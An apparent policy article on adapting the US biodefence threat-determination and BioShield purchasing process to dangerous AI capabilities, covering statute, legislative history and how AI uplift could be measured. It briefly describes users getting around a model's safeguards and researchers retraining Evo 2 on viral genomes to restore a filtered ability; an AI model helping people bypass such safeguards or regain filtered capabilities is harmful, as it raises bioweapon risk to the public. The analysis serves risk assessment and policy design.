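# Government designation of AI capabilities as threats, and the funding of safeguards against them

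## The idea and where it comes from

United States law sets out a process for the government to prepare for attacks with germs, poisons or radioactive material. An official makes a formal finding that a particular harmful organism or substance (an "agent", in biodefence) threatens the population. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then states which drug or vaccine the country needs against it, and how much. The government buys it with money that Congress has set aside. A similar process for artificial intelligence would start with a finding that something AI systems can do, such as helping an untrained person to produce a pathogen, is a threat. The government would then state which safeguards it needs and pay for them with public money.

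Anthrax is the clearest example of the original. According to *Project Bioshield* (2007), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the anthrax attacks of September and October 2001 highlighted the need for medicines of this kind. On 20 January 2004 (the date given in HHS's *Medical Countermeasures for Anthrax*), the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that anthrax was a material threat to the US population, sufficient to affect national security. In March HHS announced that it wanted up to 75 million doses of a new vaccine, enough for 25 million people, as CIDRAP News reported in *HHS to buy up to 75 million doses of new anthrax vaccine* (2004). In November it awarded VaxGen an $877.5 million contract for those doses, or $11.70 a dose, which it announced as the first contract under Project BioShield, the purchasing programme.

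In the autumn of 2003, Congress appropriated the $5.6 billion that became BioShield's Special Reserve Fund, according to HHS's *Project BioShield Annual Report to Congress*. The Project BioShield Act, which sets out how HHS may spend the money, followed in July 2004. The money had therefore already been appropriated when the Secretary made the determination, which allowed HHS to use it for a contract with VaxGen. That contract did not yield a vaccine, and GAO reported that HHS terminated it in December 2006. Ten years after the Act, the Congressional Research Service found in *The Project BioShield Act* (2014) that the government still lacked countermeasures against many of the agents it considered most threatening.

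### Terms and institutions

A threat determination, in the general sense, is a formal finding by an authorised official that something endangers the population enough to justify set consequences in law or budget. These consequences distinguish it from an intelligence assessment, which obliges nobody to act, however alarming it is. The biodefence version is the material threat determination, which the Secretary of Homeland Security makes about a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent. It opens the way to buying medical countermeasures, which are drugs, vaccines, diagnostics or devices for use against such an agent or an epidemic disease.

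The second step produces an acquisition requirement, which states what product the government needs, how good it must be, how much is needed and by when. "Requirement" can also mean a regulatory duty, which is a legal obligation on a private party, such as a duty on an AI developer to test a model before release. The government pays to meet an acquisition requirement, while the company pays, at least at first, to meet a regulatory duty. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets stated conditions.

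In AI, a capability is what a system can do, or help a person do, when its safeguards are absent or have failed. A chatbot that refuses to explain nerve-agent synthesis still has the capability if a user can get around the refusal. Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the means they already had. If five novices in a hundred could finish a task with a search engine and fifteen could finish it with a model, the uplift would be ten percentage points. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the harm from a capability, whether it is part of the model, controls access to the model, or operates in society at large.

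A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, so users can run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards.

In biodefence, the Department of Homeland Security makes the finding that something is a threat. BioShield money goes to countermeasures against the threats it identifies, according to ASPR, the preparedness arm of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A coordinating body within HHS, the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, decides which countermeasures the country needs. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), also part of HHS, then funds late-stage development and manages BioShield purchases. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes BARDA's job as taking discoveries from government research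 programmes through regulatory approval and into the national stockpile.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, is the nearest thing to an official threat assessor for AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. AI safeguards seem to have no counterpart to BARDA.

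### Why it appeals to people concerned with AI

The idea appeals partly for economic reasons. The government is the only serious customer for a vaccine against an anthrax attack, because few people will pay for protection against an attack that will probably never reach them. A company therefore has little reason to develop the vaccine unless it expects the government to buy it. According to IFP, BARDA exists to involve private firms in developing defences against high-risk, low-probability hazards that commercial markets do not address.

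Some AI safeguards are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups many of them under societal resilience, the ability of society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and protocols for responding to AI-assisted cyberattacks. The report describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested, and says industry-linked initiatives have announced funding in the tens of millions of dollars. Requests for public money are also modest by biodefence standards. NTI (2025), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asked Congress for at least $8 million a year so that CAISI could develop safety standards for areas where AI and biology overlap. IFP has recommended a total CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year. The anthrax contract alone was worth more than ten times that, though the comparison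 gives only a sense of scale because a testing centre's annual budget and a national vaccine stockpile are different kinds of expense.

The economic argument for a public buyer is strongest for safeguards outside the model. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, observe that the main developers already make costly voluntary efforts to improve safety through model design, training data and limits on use. A developer has its own reasons to stop its product from helping a poisoner, but much weaker reasons to pay for disease surveillance, or for screening at DNA companies with which it does no business. And once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, no company controls its use.

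The other attraction is having a procedure ready. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to scenarios in which AI threatens national security, and found gaps. The question has since become practical. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, called new model releases "national security events" and pointed out that AI companies now withhold their best models from the public because of what those models can do in cyberattacks. The June 2026 restrictions on models from the US developer Anthropic were not based on a standing procedure like the one in biodefence.

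The government has improvised in other ways too. An executive order of the same month directs the federal cybersecurity agency to expand its AI-enabled defensive tools. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane*, President Trump signed a narrower version than first planned, with an early-access window of 30 days instead of 90. The foundation argues that the government also needs a practical way to buy the best American models for its own defence. It is therefore calling for the third step without the first two.

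A chain of decisions like BioShield's would settle in advance who decides that a capability is a threat and what happens next. It is less clear that anyone could write such rules early enough for AI, since the government knew about anthrax long before BioShield became law in 2004.

### How far anyone has proposed it

As of October 2026, no bill, executive order or published paper appears to combine all three steps for AI. Many separate pieces exist, and most are versions of the first step.

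One of the earliest proposals in the U.S. Congress was the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (H.R. 4704), which Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced with Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, in 2023. It would have directed the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response at the Department of Health and Human Services to "conduct risk assessments and implement strategic initiatives or activities" on whether advances in AI can help someone develop novel pathogens, bioweapons or chemical weapons, intentionally or not. The bill mentions open-source models and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Under the bill, the work "may include" monitoring and research on global catastrophic biological risks, and a summary of the assessment in the National Health Security Strategy. Because these were optional, the Assistant Secretary could have complied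 without publishing a conclusion.

That is about half of the first step, because the bill sets no threshold and does not require any official to decide whether a capability counts as a threat. It also contains no acquisition requirement and no funding. Oddly, it assigns the assessment to the same office that houses the countermeasures enterprise, which handles the second step in biodefence, but does not require that office to do more than the assessment. The last action in LegiScan's history of the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) is the House's referral of the bill to its Subcommittee on Health on 21 July 2023. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks the bill as defunct.

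The Department of Homeland Security, which made the anthrax determination, has also assessed AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for a study of the risk that AI could help develop biological weapons, and the department delivered its report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to the White House in April 2024, as Axios reported in *DHS* (2024). The report's advice included internal testing by developers and legal protection for people who report vulnerabilities. It covered the same classes of weapon as the department's material threat determinations, but its conclusions had no legal effect. Defense One (2024) noted that the findings were not enforceable mandates.

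A later bill, H.R. 1736, would also require assessment, in the form of periodic reports from the Department of Homeland Security to Congress on terrorist use of generative AI. It passed the House on 19 November 2025 and went to a Senate committee, according to The Lobby News' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025).

A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act* (2025), is closer to the second step. It assumes that misuse of AI can threaten national health security and would have HHS write a strategy with preparedness goals, metrics for success and a list of gaps in public health capabilities. Those goals and gaps could be used to write an acquisition requirement, though a strategy need not specify a product, quantity or date. In May 2026, the bill tracker LegiList still listed the February 2025 referral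 to committee as the most recent action.

The Hoover essay, by Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt (the former head of Google) and Jason Matheny, comes closer to linking government designation of threats with work on safeguards. It proposes making the US government "formally responsible for authoritatively evaluating" two kinds of threat: what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models, and loss of control over a highly capable model. Work on countermeasures and preparedness would follow from that evaluation. The argument draws partly on biology. People who study a threat usually know best what it takes to counter it, and vaccine designers have to work with the dangerous pathogen itself, in costly high-containment laboratories. Zelikow and colleagues expect that countermeasures to AI threats will likewise probably involve advanced AI, so the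 government will need the frontier companies' help both to assess the threat and to build the defence, perhaps with classified data that only the government holds.

This gives a strong version of the first step and a good account of how it feeds the second, but it lacks a fixed link between a finding and its consequence. Evaluators would inform democratic government, which would weigh risk against benefit. For the most extreme case, AI systems that speed up their own improvement, the essay suggests "a playbook of options", which leaves the choice open until the moment comes. The essay does describe one consequence that could follow without any government decision. If official analyses showed catastrophic risks far out of proportion to a product's usefulness, its maker would face liability large enough to bankrupt even the biggest companies. The developer would then bear the cost, which under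 BioShield falls on the public. The essay treats money as one item in the design of a public-private partnership, alongside electric power, permits and access to hardware.

The most recent of the three main proposals comes from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded body of former senior policymakers founded in 2014. After a public meeting on 4 June 2026, it made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program for Biodefense, a plan to develop technologies against all biological threats. It announced the change on 7 July in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026). The Commission's full update, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives two main pieces of evidence. In controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. A better plan is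 still some way from a weapon, so the trials support concern about uplift more than they measure it. Researchers also showed in late 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that they escaped most commercial DNA screening programs, a safeguard already in use.

On this basis, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recommends investments that include secure facilities for testing frontier, open-weight and specialised biological models before deployment, tools for tracing AI-generated sequences, and adaptive screening at DNA synthesis companies and cloud laboratories. Of everything published so far, this comes closest to a list of AI safeguards to buy. It is still not an acquisition requirement like those for anthrax, because no item has a quantity, a performance standard or a deadline. The Commission asserts the threat on its own authority and proposes no official finding. It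 also does not specify a sum or a reserved fund for the investments.

Other proposals replace the purchase with a regulatory duty. Senator Tom Cotton's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), from January 2026, would have the Secretary of Commerce require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Private firms would then have to supply one of the safeguards on the Commission's list, with no prior finding about AI. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes three phases that look rather like the biodefence chain. Developers first decide which events count as incidents. When one occurs, they promptly notify a government agency, which acts to contain it, and they then strengthen their own security and safety procedures.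 But the trigger is an incident after public release, whereas Homeland Security can designate an agent before anyone has used it.

Congress would have to change existing biodefence law before a finding about an AI capability could release money from a fund like BioShield's. A material threat determination concerns a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and an AI model is none of these. BARDA's mandate has a similar limit. IFP's *PAHPA RFI*, a set of recommendations to Congress, traces that limit to 2006, when the biological threats planners had in mind were mostly known pathogens such as anthrax, and proposes widening the mandate to cover threats not yet identified. The wider mandate might well cover a pathogen designed with AI, but it would not cover the model that helped to design it.

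## The material threat determination in biodefence law

The restriction to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents comes from the Project BioShield Act of 2004, whose rules, as amended, are in 42 U.S.C. § 247d–6b. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines which agents pose a material threat, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) decides how to respond. The determination does not commit any money, so an agent can stay on the list for years without HHS buying any countermeasures against it.

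### The steps in the statute

The process starts with the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must assess "current and emerging threats" from these agents "on an ongoing basis" and determine which agents present "a material threat against the United States population sufficient to affect national security". The Secretary must consult HHS and, where appropriate, the heads of other agencies, but does not need their agreement. The Secretary must also use all relevant information to which the department is entitled, including classified intelligence.

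Congress gave little other guidance. The statute does not define "material" or specify how large an effect on national security has to be. It sets no minimum number of deaths, minimum probability of attack or standard of proof. It also sets no deadline for assessing a newly discovered agent and no expiry date for a determination. The word "emerging" does allow the Secretary to act on an agent that nobody has yet used as a weapon.

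The Secretary of HHS then assesses what exposure to the same agents would do to the health of the US population, and determines for which of them "countermeasures are necessary to protect the public health". HHS may find that no countermeasure is necessary even for an agent that threatens national security. If a gas kills within minutes, for example, HHS might conclude that no drug could reach the victims in time and that the money would be better spent on masks or detectors. Congress also left "necessary" undefined, so HHS has to judge how many lives a drug must save, or how poor the existing treatments must be, before a new one is necessary.

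The two Secretaries must promptly notify four congressional committees, two in each chamber, when either of them makes a determination. Since 2019 they have also had to send Congress all current material threat determinations every year, and a 2022 amendment set the date as 15 March. Before 2019 the law required only notices of new determinations, so a member of Congress who wanted the whole list had to compile it from those notices. Neither rule requires the departments to publish the list.

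HHS, in consultation with Homeland Security, then assesses which specific countermeasures are available against the listed threats and whether they are appropriate. The law does call for this assessment to be published, though HHS may withhold anything that would reveal weaknesses in public health defences. A list of diseases for which the country has no treatment would be useful to attackers as well as to companies looking for work.

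If a suitable product does not exist, or is sold only for some other use, the two Secretaries may ask the President to approve a public call for its development. Their proposal should include, as far as practicable, the quantity, the minimum safety and effectiveness, and an estimated price per dose. It also commits the Secretaries to making the Special Reserve Fund available to buy the product when somebody first develops one that meets the conditions. Companies have reason to be cautious about this commitment, because the Secretaries do not have to issue a call, even for a serious threat with no treatment. The commitment is also subject to the availability of appropriations, so a later Congress can decline to fund it.

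HHS makes the spending decisions. Its Secretary, in consultation with Homeland Security, identifies which products are appropriate to buy for the national stockpile with the fund's money. The Secretary has to consider how much the stockpile needs, whether manufacturers can produce and deliver enough within ten years, and whether the product lacks a significant commercial market. The statute does not assign weights to these considerations, and a commercial market counts against a purchase without ruling it out.

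HHS can buy a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already approved, or one for which the data support a "reasonable conclusion" that it will qualify for approval within ten years. The limit was eight years until Congress extended it in 2013. BioShield differs from ordinary government purchasing because it allows contracts for unfinished products, which is how the government came to sign one for an anthrax vaccine that was never delivered.

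Until 2016 the President also had to approve each purchase. The two Secretaries sent a joint recommendation to the White House, in coordination with its budget office, and if the President approved it, Homeland Security made an agreement with HHS for the purchase. Congress removed these steps in December 2016. HHS now notifies the relevant committees of each decision to use the fund, with information about possible suppliers and the reasons for rejecting any of them, and BARDA's director carries out the purchase. The President's only remaining role is in the call for products that do not yet exist.

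The 2016 changes concentrated the later steps in HHS, which now judges the need, chooses the product and signs the contract. Homeland Security alone still makes the initial material threat determination, and HHS must consult it afterwards. This leaves one outside check on what HHS can buy, because HHS cannot add an agent to the list on its own.

On a literal reading of the statute, the fund could buy some products even if Homeland Security had not listed the agent they target. The fund can buy only a "security countermeasure", which the statute defines in two alternative ways. The first requires a material threat determination, a finding of need by HHS and sufficient evidence about the product. The second requires only that the FDA has authorised the product for emergency use. HHS would still have to judge such a product appropriate for the stockpile.

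### What the finding measures

Because the statute gives little guidance, a determination depends mostly on the study behind it, which Homeland Security calls a material threat assessment. Analysts define a plausible attack by choosing a quantity of the agent that an adversary could realistically obtain, a way of releasing it, and a place. They then estimate how many people the release would expose. HHS uses that figure to work out how many people would fall ill or die, and how many of them treatment could save.

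The result is an estimate of consequences if the attack happens. It is a different thing from an estimate of how likely the attack is, and the two can give very different orderings. Suppose that one agent, released over a large city, would expose 400,000 people, and that another, easier to obtain, would expose 2,000. Suppose also that the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 10,000 for the first agent and 1 in 50 for the second. The expected number of people exposed is then 40 a year for each of them. An analyst who multiplies probability by consequences would treat them as equal, while a scenario assessment puts the first far ahead. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

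There are good reasons to leave the probability out. Attacks of this kind are so rare that their past frequency is almost useless for predicting the next one, and an attacker can change plans after learning which treatments the government has bought. A country might also reasonably protect itself against an unlikely disaster that it could not withstand. But the assessment still involves probability, because somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible. An assessor who doubts that any group could grow and dry a particular bacterium will leave out the scenario or reduce its scale, which lowers the exposure figure. Outsiders will find this judgement about likelihood harder to see than an explicit probability.

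The weakness of this approach is that it does not rank threats. An agent is either found to be a material threat or not, so when money is short, HHS cannot tell from ten such findings which agent to deal with first.

The government handles that problem partly through a second list. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) describes how the countermeasures enterprise, an interagency body led by HHS, chooses its "priority threats". Homeland Security works with the intelligence agencies to understand adversaries and deliberate threats. Other partners, who study human and animal health together, consider how and where a new pathogen could emerge naturally. The enterprise combines this information with estimates of each threat's potential to cause a public health emergency and gives priority to the threats that pose the greatest risk to national security.

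ASPR presents the exercise as a way to narrow the possibilities to what is "most likely", so it considers likelihood, which the statutory test leaves out. The priority list also covers naturally emerging disease, whereas the scenarios behind material threat determinations are attacks. An agent can therefore be very important to HHS's planning without having a determination. The description comes from a short explanatory article and does not show how the enterprise weighs likelihood against harm.

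### The list of determinations

Anthrax became the first agent on the list in January 2004. BioShield contracts indicate some of the later additions, because the fund normally pays only for products against listed agents. A 2007 report by the Congressional Research Service listed contracts for countermeasures against anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, and radiological or nuclear agents. By 2014, the Service's list also included nerve agents. Homeland Security had almost certainly made a determination for each of these by the time of the contract.

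The government made more determinations than purchases. Homeland Security added the Ebola virus in September 2006, and by 2007 the list also included plague, tularaemia, typhus, glanders, melioidosis, and the Marburg and Junín viruses, both of which cause haemorrhagic fever. Military planners and microbiologists had worried about most of these agents for decades. Much of the early work therefore gave formal status to threats that the government already recognised, which is easier than identifying a new one.

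The speed of the process is harder to judge. The anthrax determination came about 27 months after the attacks of autumn 2001. That interval is a poor measure of how long an assessment takes, because Congress created the Department of Homeland Security only in November 2002 and the department had to set up the process first. Still, anthrax had already killed people in the United States, so the government had strong reason to hurry. The statute has never required a faster pace.

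Purchases changed slowly after the first few years. Between the 2007 and 2014 reports, HHS began buying countermeasures against only one more kind of agent. Purchases are a poor measure of how often Homeland Security revised its list, since HHS may decide that a listed agent needs no new countermeasure, or may find nothing worth buying. They can also lag years behind a determination. In 2014, Ebola had been on the list for almost eight years but was still absent from the Congressional Research Service's account of BioShield spending.

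### Other consequences of a determination

A material threat determination is one of the legal grounds on which HHS can open the way for the FDA to authorise an unapproved medical product in an emergency. In August 2014, during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, HHS relied on Homeland Security's 2006 determination about the virus to allow emergency use of new diagnostic tests. Homeland Security had made the finding with attacks in mind, and HHS applied it to a natural epidemic. Having the finding ready was a real advantage, because nobody had to begin a new assessment in the middle of the outbreak. However, a determination without an expiry date can also acquire legal effects in circumstances that Homeland Security did not assess when making it.

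Companies had a more direct interest in the priority review voucher. Congress created it for medical countermeasures in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which also removed the requirement for presidential approval of BioShield purchases. A company that wins FDA approval for a new drug or vaccine against a listed threat receives a voucher, which it can use to get a faster FDA review of a different product or sell to another company. The faster review takes six months instead of the typical ten, according to *Strengthening the US Medical Countermeasure Enterprise for Biological Threats* (Ravi and Adalja, 2017).

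If a new heart drug would earn $1 billion a year and a voucher brings it to market four months earlier, the voucher's buyer gains roughly $330 million in early sales. The reward for an anthrax or smallpox treatment can thus come from the market for an unrelated medicine, without a government appropriation. For a small developer, the reward partly makes up for the missing commercial market. It also makes Homeland Security's list commercially valuable, because a company working on an unlisted agent cannot earn this voucher however good its product is.

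Ravi and Adalja warned that faster reviews could place a considerable burden on the FDA, and recommended more base funding so that it could hire and train reviewers. A voucher's price depends on which other drugs are waiting for review, so the reward for a countermeasure does not rise with the number of lives it would save. The company receives the voucher when the product is approved, even if the government never stockpiles it.

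New vouchers appear to be unavailable at present. The original law barred the FDA from awarding them after 1 October 2023. A bill summarised in the Senate health committee's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)* would have renewed the programme through fiscal year 2028, but Congress did not enact it, and no later law seems to have revived the programme. A determination made today would bring a company closer to a BioShield sale and could support emergency use of its product, but it would probably not bring a voucher.

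Another benefit lets competitors cooperate. HHS, in coordination with the Attorney General and Homeland Security, can hold meetings with companies developing security countermeasures. If the companies sign a written agreement at such a meeting, and both the Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission approve it, conduct under the agreement is exempt from antitrust law. This could help when several firms each hold part of what a vaccine requires. The exemption also covers some pandemic products and other countermeasures, so a company does not always need a material threat determination to benefit. Like the voucher, the exemption needs periodic renewal, and the Senate HELP Committee's bill would have extended it through fiscal year 2028.

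### Where reauthorisation stands

These renewals are part of a larger law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), which Congress passed in 2006 and renewed in 2013 and 2019. The 2006 act established BARDA. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024) describes how each renewal followed the most recent emergency. The 2013 renewal came after the H1N1 influenza pandemic, which had mainly affected children, and added provisions for children's medical needs. The 2019 renewal came after Ebola and Zika, and added programmes on infectious disease. Covid-19 then tested the system, and many of the law's provisions expired in September 2023 or earlier without another renewal.

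Most of the expired provisions were authorisations of appropriations, in which Congress approves a programme's funding level in advance. Congress can still fund a programme after its authorisation expires, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it did so for several in 2024, including grants to state health departments and hospitals. A smaller group of provisions stops applying on a fixed date. Congress extended seven of these to the end of 2024, including the power to reassign state and local health staff temporarily during an emergency.

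In the U.S. Code, as amended through December 2022, Homeland Security's duty to assess threats has no end date, and the authorisation for the Special Reserve Fund runs through fiscal year 2028. Homeland Security can therefore still issue a material threat determination for a new agent at the end of 2026, and HHS can still buy a countermeasure against it if Congress provides the money. The surrounding programmes are less certain. In the same text, the authorisation for the Strategic National Stockpile, which holds most of what the fund buys, ran only to 2023.

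Congress has tried to settle it several times. In July 2023 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved two bills, mostly with votes from the Republican majority, and its Democratic members introduced their own. The Senate health committee reported its bill that September. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main dispute was about scope. The Senate bill included a title on drug shortages, while the House majority thought the FDA's role in shortages belonged in other legislation.

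The Senate bill's section on the stockpile and material threats would have extended Project BioShield through 2033 and encouraged BARDA to prepare for "Disease X", an as yet unknown pathogen, by supporting countermeasures against whole families of viruses. Another section would have directed HHS to commission a National Academies study of the vulnerabilities that AI could create for health security. Like the bills on AI and biosecurity of the same period, it would have produced an assessment with no legal consequences.

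Renewal came closest to passing in December 2024. Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, written for the association of state health officials, reports that congressional leaders included it in an end-of-year funding package. They removed it, along with much else, after members of President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the package's size and scope. Because the reported objection was to the package as a whole, it is weak evidence of opposition to biodefence spending.

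The delay affects private firms even where the programmes continue. At a panel that Murphy describes, Phyllis Arthur of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, said that BARDA and BioShield reduce companies' risk by assuring them of a partner with sustained funding. Another speaker, Julie Gerberding, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, criticised "boom and bust" funding. The association's members gain from government contracts, but Arthur's point follows from the way BioShield works, because a company that may need ten years to finish a product has to believe that the government will still be there to buy it.

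The administration has been moving responsibility towards the states. Executive Order 14239 proposes that states evaluate and manage their own readiness, including their supplies of medical countermeasures, and it replaces the "all-hazards" approach named in PAHPA's title with a "risk-informed" one. Homeland Security's findings and BioShield purchases are both federal, so the order does not obviously change either, though it could change who stores and distributes the countermeasures.

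Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and physician, took over the House effort in early 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-leader. They asked interested groups for advice and, on 24 November, introduced the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which keeps the old acronym. *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, attributes uncertainty among health agencies, private partners and supply chains to the expiry of core authorities in 2023. It presents the bill as a way to secure the main federal preparedness programmes, including countermeasure development and the national stockpile, and to strengthen congressional oversight of them.

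Dunn and Trahan introduced the bill less than six weeks before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Unless both chambers act unusually fast, or leaders add the text to another year-end package, the proposal will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

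## What would be designated, and on what evidence

Homeland Security's first material threat determination was for the anthrax bacterium, which has hardly changed since. A laboratory can test a powder for it, and a vaccine that protected people in 2005 should still protect them in 2026.

An AI model's capabilities vary with its version, the safeguards around it, the software connected to it and the skill of the person using it, so a government has no fixed object to designate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), observes that developers and policymakers still lack clear and consistently applied boundaries around the capabilities that create the greatest biological risk. A government would have to decide what kind of thing it was designating before it could judge whether the evidence was good enough.

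### What the finding could name

The government could designate a named model, such as the second version of a particular company's system. It could instead designate a capability in any system that reaches a stated level, such as helping people with a science degree but no laboratory training produce influenza virus, with at least one in five succeeding. It could also designate a combination of tools, such as a general model connected to a program that designs proteins. The broadest option is a route to harm, meaning all the steps from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, with AI helping at one or more of them.

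A named model is the closest match to an organism on Homeland Security's list. It is easy to specify, and the developer knows at once that the finding concerns its product. But naming a model works less well when the model is dangerous only if its safeguards fail. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay from a biosecurity non-profit, says officials feared that users could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model and reach its offensive cyber capabilities. If the government designates such a model in the form the company sells, the finding depends on whether anyone has yet discovered a way round the safeguards, and it could suddenly become wrong. A finding about a capability avoids this problem because it concerns what the system can do without its safeguards. The strength of the safeguards still matters because it affects how many people can reach the capability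 today.

Designating models by name works even less well for open-weight models. Users can copy, rename and further train them, and the copies may differ from the original in important ways. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it on data from 110 such viruses, which, Chan and colleagues report, gave it a modest version of an ability that the filtering was meant to prevent. If a government had tested Evo 2 on release and correctly found nothing worrying, that result would not have held for the retrained version. A capability finding would cover both versions, though somebody would still have to test the retrained one.

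There are also many specialised tools like Evo 2. An analysis cited in the same review counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, and almost as many appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The analysts examined 57 leading tools closely and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools they classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. A register of named models would be long, and it would include many that no company could withdraw.

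A capability finding also needs careful wording. Many of these tools are hard for an untrained person to operate, so a finding about what novices can do would miss them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes lowering the barriers to existing biological capabilities from raising the ceiling of harm, which means helping even skilled people make something more harmful than they otherwise could. A government would probably need a separate finding for each, because they involve different users and evidence.

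The Forum's main concern is a general model that directs a specialised tool. An AI agent (a model that plans and carries out work with outside software, unrelated to the biological agents in the statute) can choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs, so the user needs less expertise. The brief cites a June 2026 RAND Corporation assessment in which agents could already perform the initial steps of selecting and operating several biological tools. Testers who examine the general model and the tool separately could pass both and miss what the two can do together.

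Designating a capability and requiring testers to look for it in combinations of models and tools is more practical than designating each combination. Ten general models and 57 tools make 570 pairs, not counting different versions or chains of three tools, so a list of combinations would grow too fast.

The hardest case is a capability spread over several models. One model might plan the work, a second might write the code, and an open-weight model might answer the questions that the others refuse. The best laboratory evidence so far comes from a setting like this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which participants could switch freely among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, or use several at once. Because the trial measured any uplift from the models together, it could not support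 a finding against any one of them.

A route to harm covers all these cases, and it also covers work that isn't biology. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) divides a bacterial attack into broad categories of activity, then elements, then specific tasks, then the questions an attacker would ask and the prompts that would put those questions to a model. The scheme includes choosing a target and avoiding detection, where a model can help without knowing any microbiology. But a route doesn't specify a level of capability. A finding that "AI-assisted production of influenza" is a threat would have been as true of a weak chatbot in 2022 as of a frontier model now, and it would add little to a finding about influenza itself.

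The most workable unit to designate is therefore a capability at a stated level, defined by the part of a route that it makes easier. The finding would specify the users, the task and the success rate, and an annex would list the models and combinations in which testers had found the capability. Officials could update the annex for each new model without changing the finding. The level need not be fully public, and Executive Order 14409 already provides for a classified test.

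### What "material" could mean

The biodefence approach, which looks at the consequences of an attack and mostly leaves out its likelihood, does not work well for AI. If a chatbot helps somebody make a known virus, the virus is no deadlier than before, but more people could make it. An official who looked only at the consequences of a release would conclude that the chatbot made no difference. The exception is a tool that makes more harmful attacks possible than before, for which the traditional estimate of consequences still provides most of what an official needs to assess the threat.

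A definition of "material" for AI would therefore need to include uplift, the number of people able to use it, and the severity of the harm. A simple calculation connects them:

added deaths per year = serious attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × deaths from a success

Uplift on its own is a poor measure of a threat because it leaves out how many people a successful attack would kill. In an invented example, five people a year make a serious attempt, AI raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a success kills 500,000 people. AI then adds 5 × 0.002 × 500,000, or 5,000, expected deaths a year. If a success killed 500 people, the same tripling would add only five.

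*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes this kind of calculation using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. It assumes that AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

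This is the most useful available translation of a test result into a threat, but it depends heavily on how many people an epidemic would kill. An extra 0.85% chance a year and 12,000 expected deaths imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If a lone attacker's epidemic would more likely kill 100,000, the same capability would cause about 850 additional expected deaths a year. People who agree about what the model can do could therefore still disagree about whether the capability is material.

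The number of people who would attempt an attack is no more certain. AI may also increase that number, since Ackerman and colleagues point out that access to a capable model may make an attacker more confident of success and so more willing to begin. Small extremist cells matter here because they are more likely than states to attempt an attack, they gain more from assistance since they start with less skill, and they can still do substantial harm.

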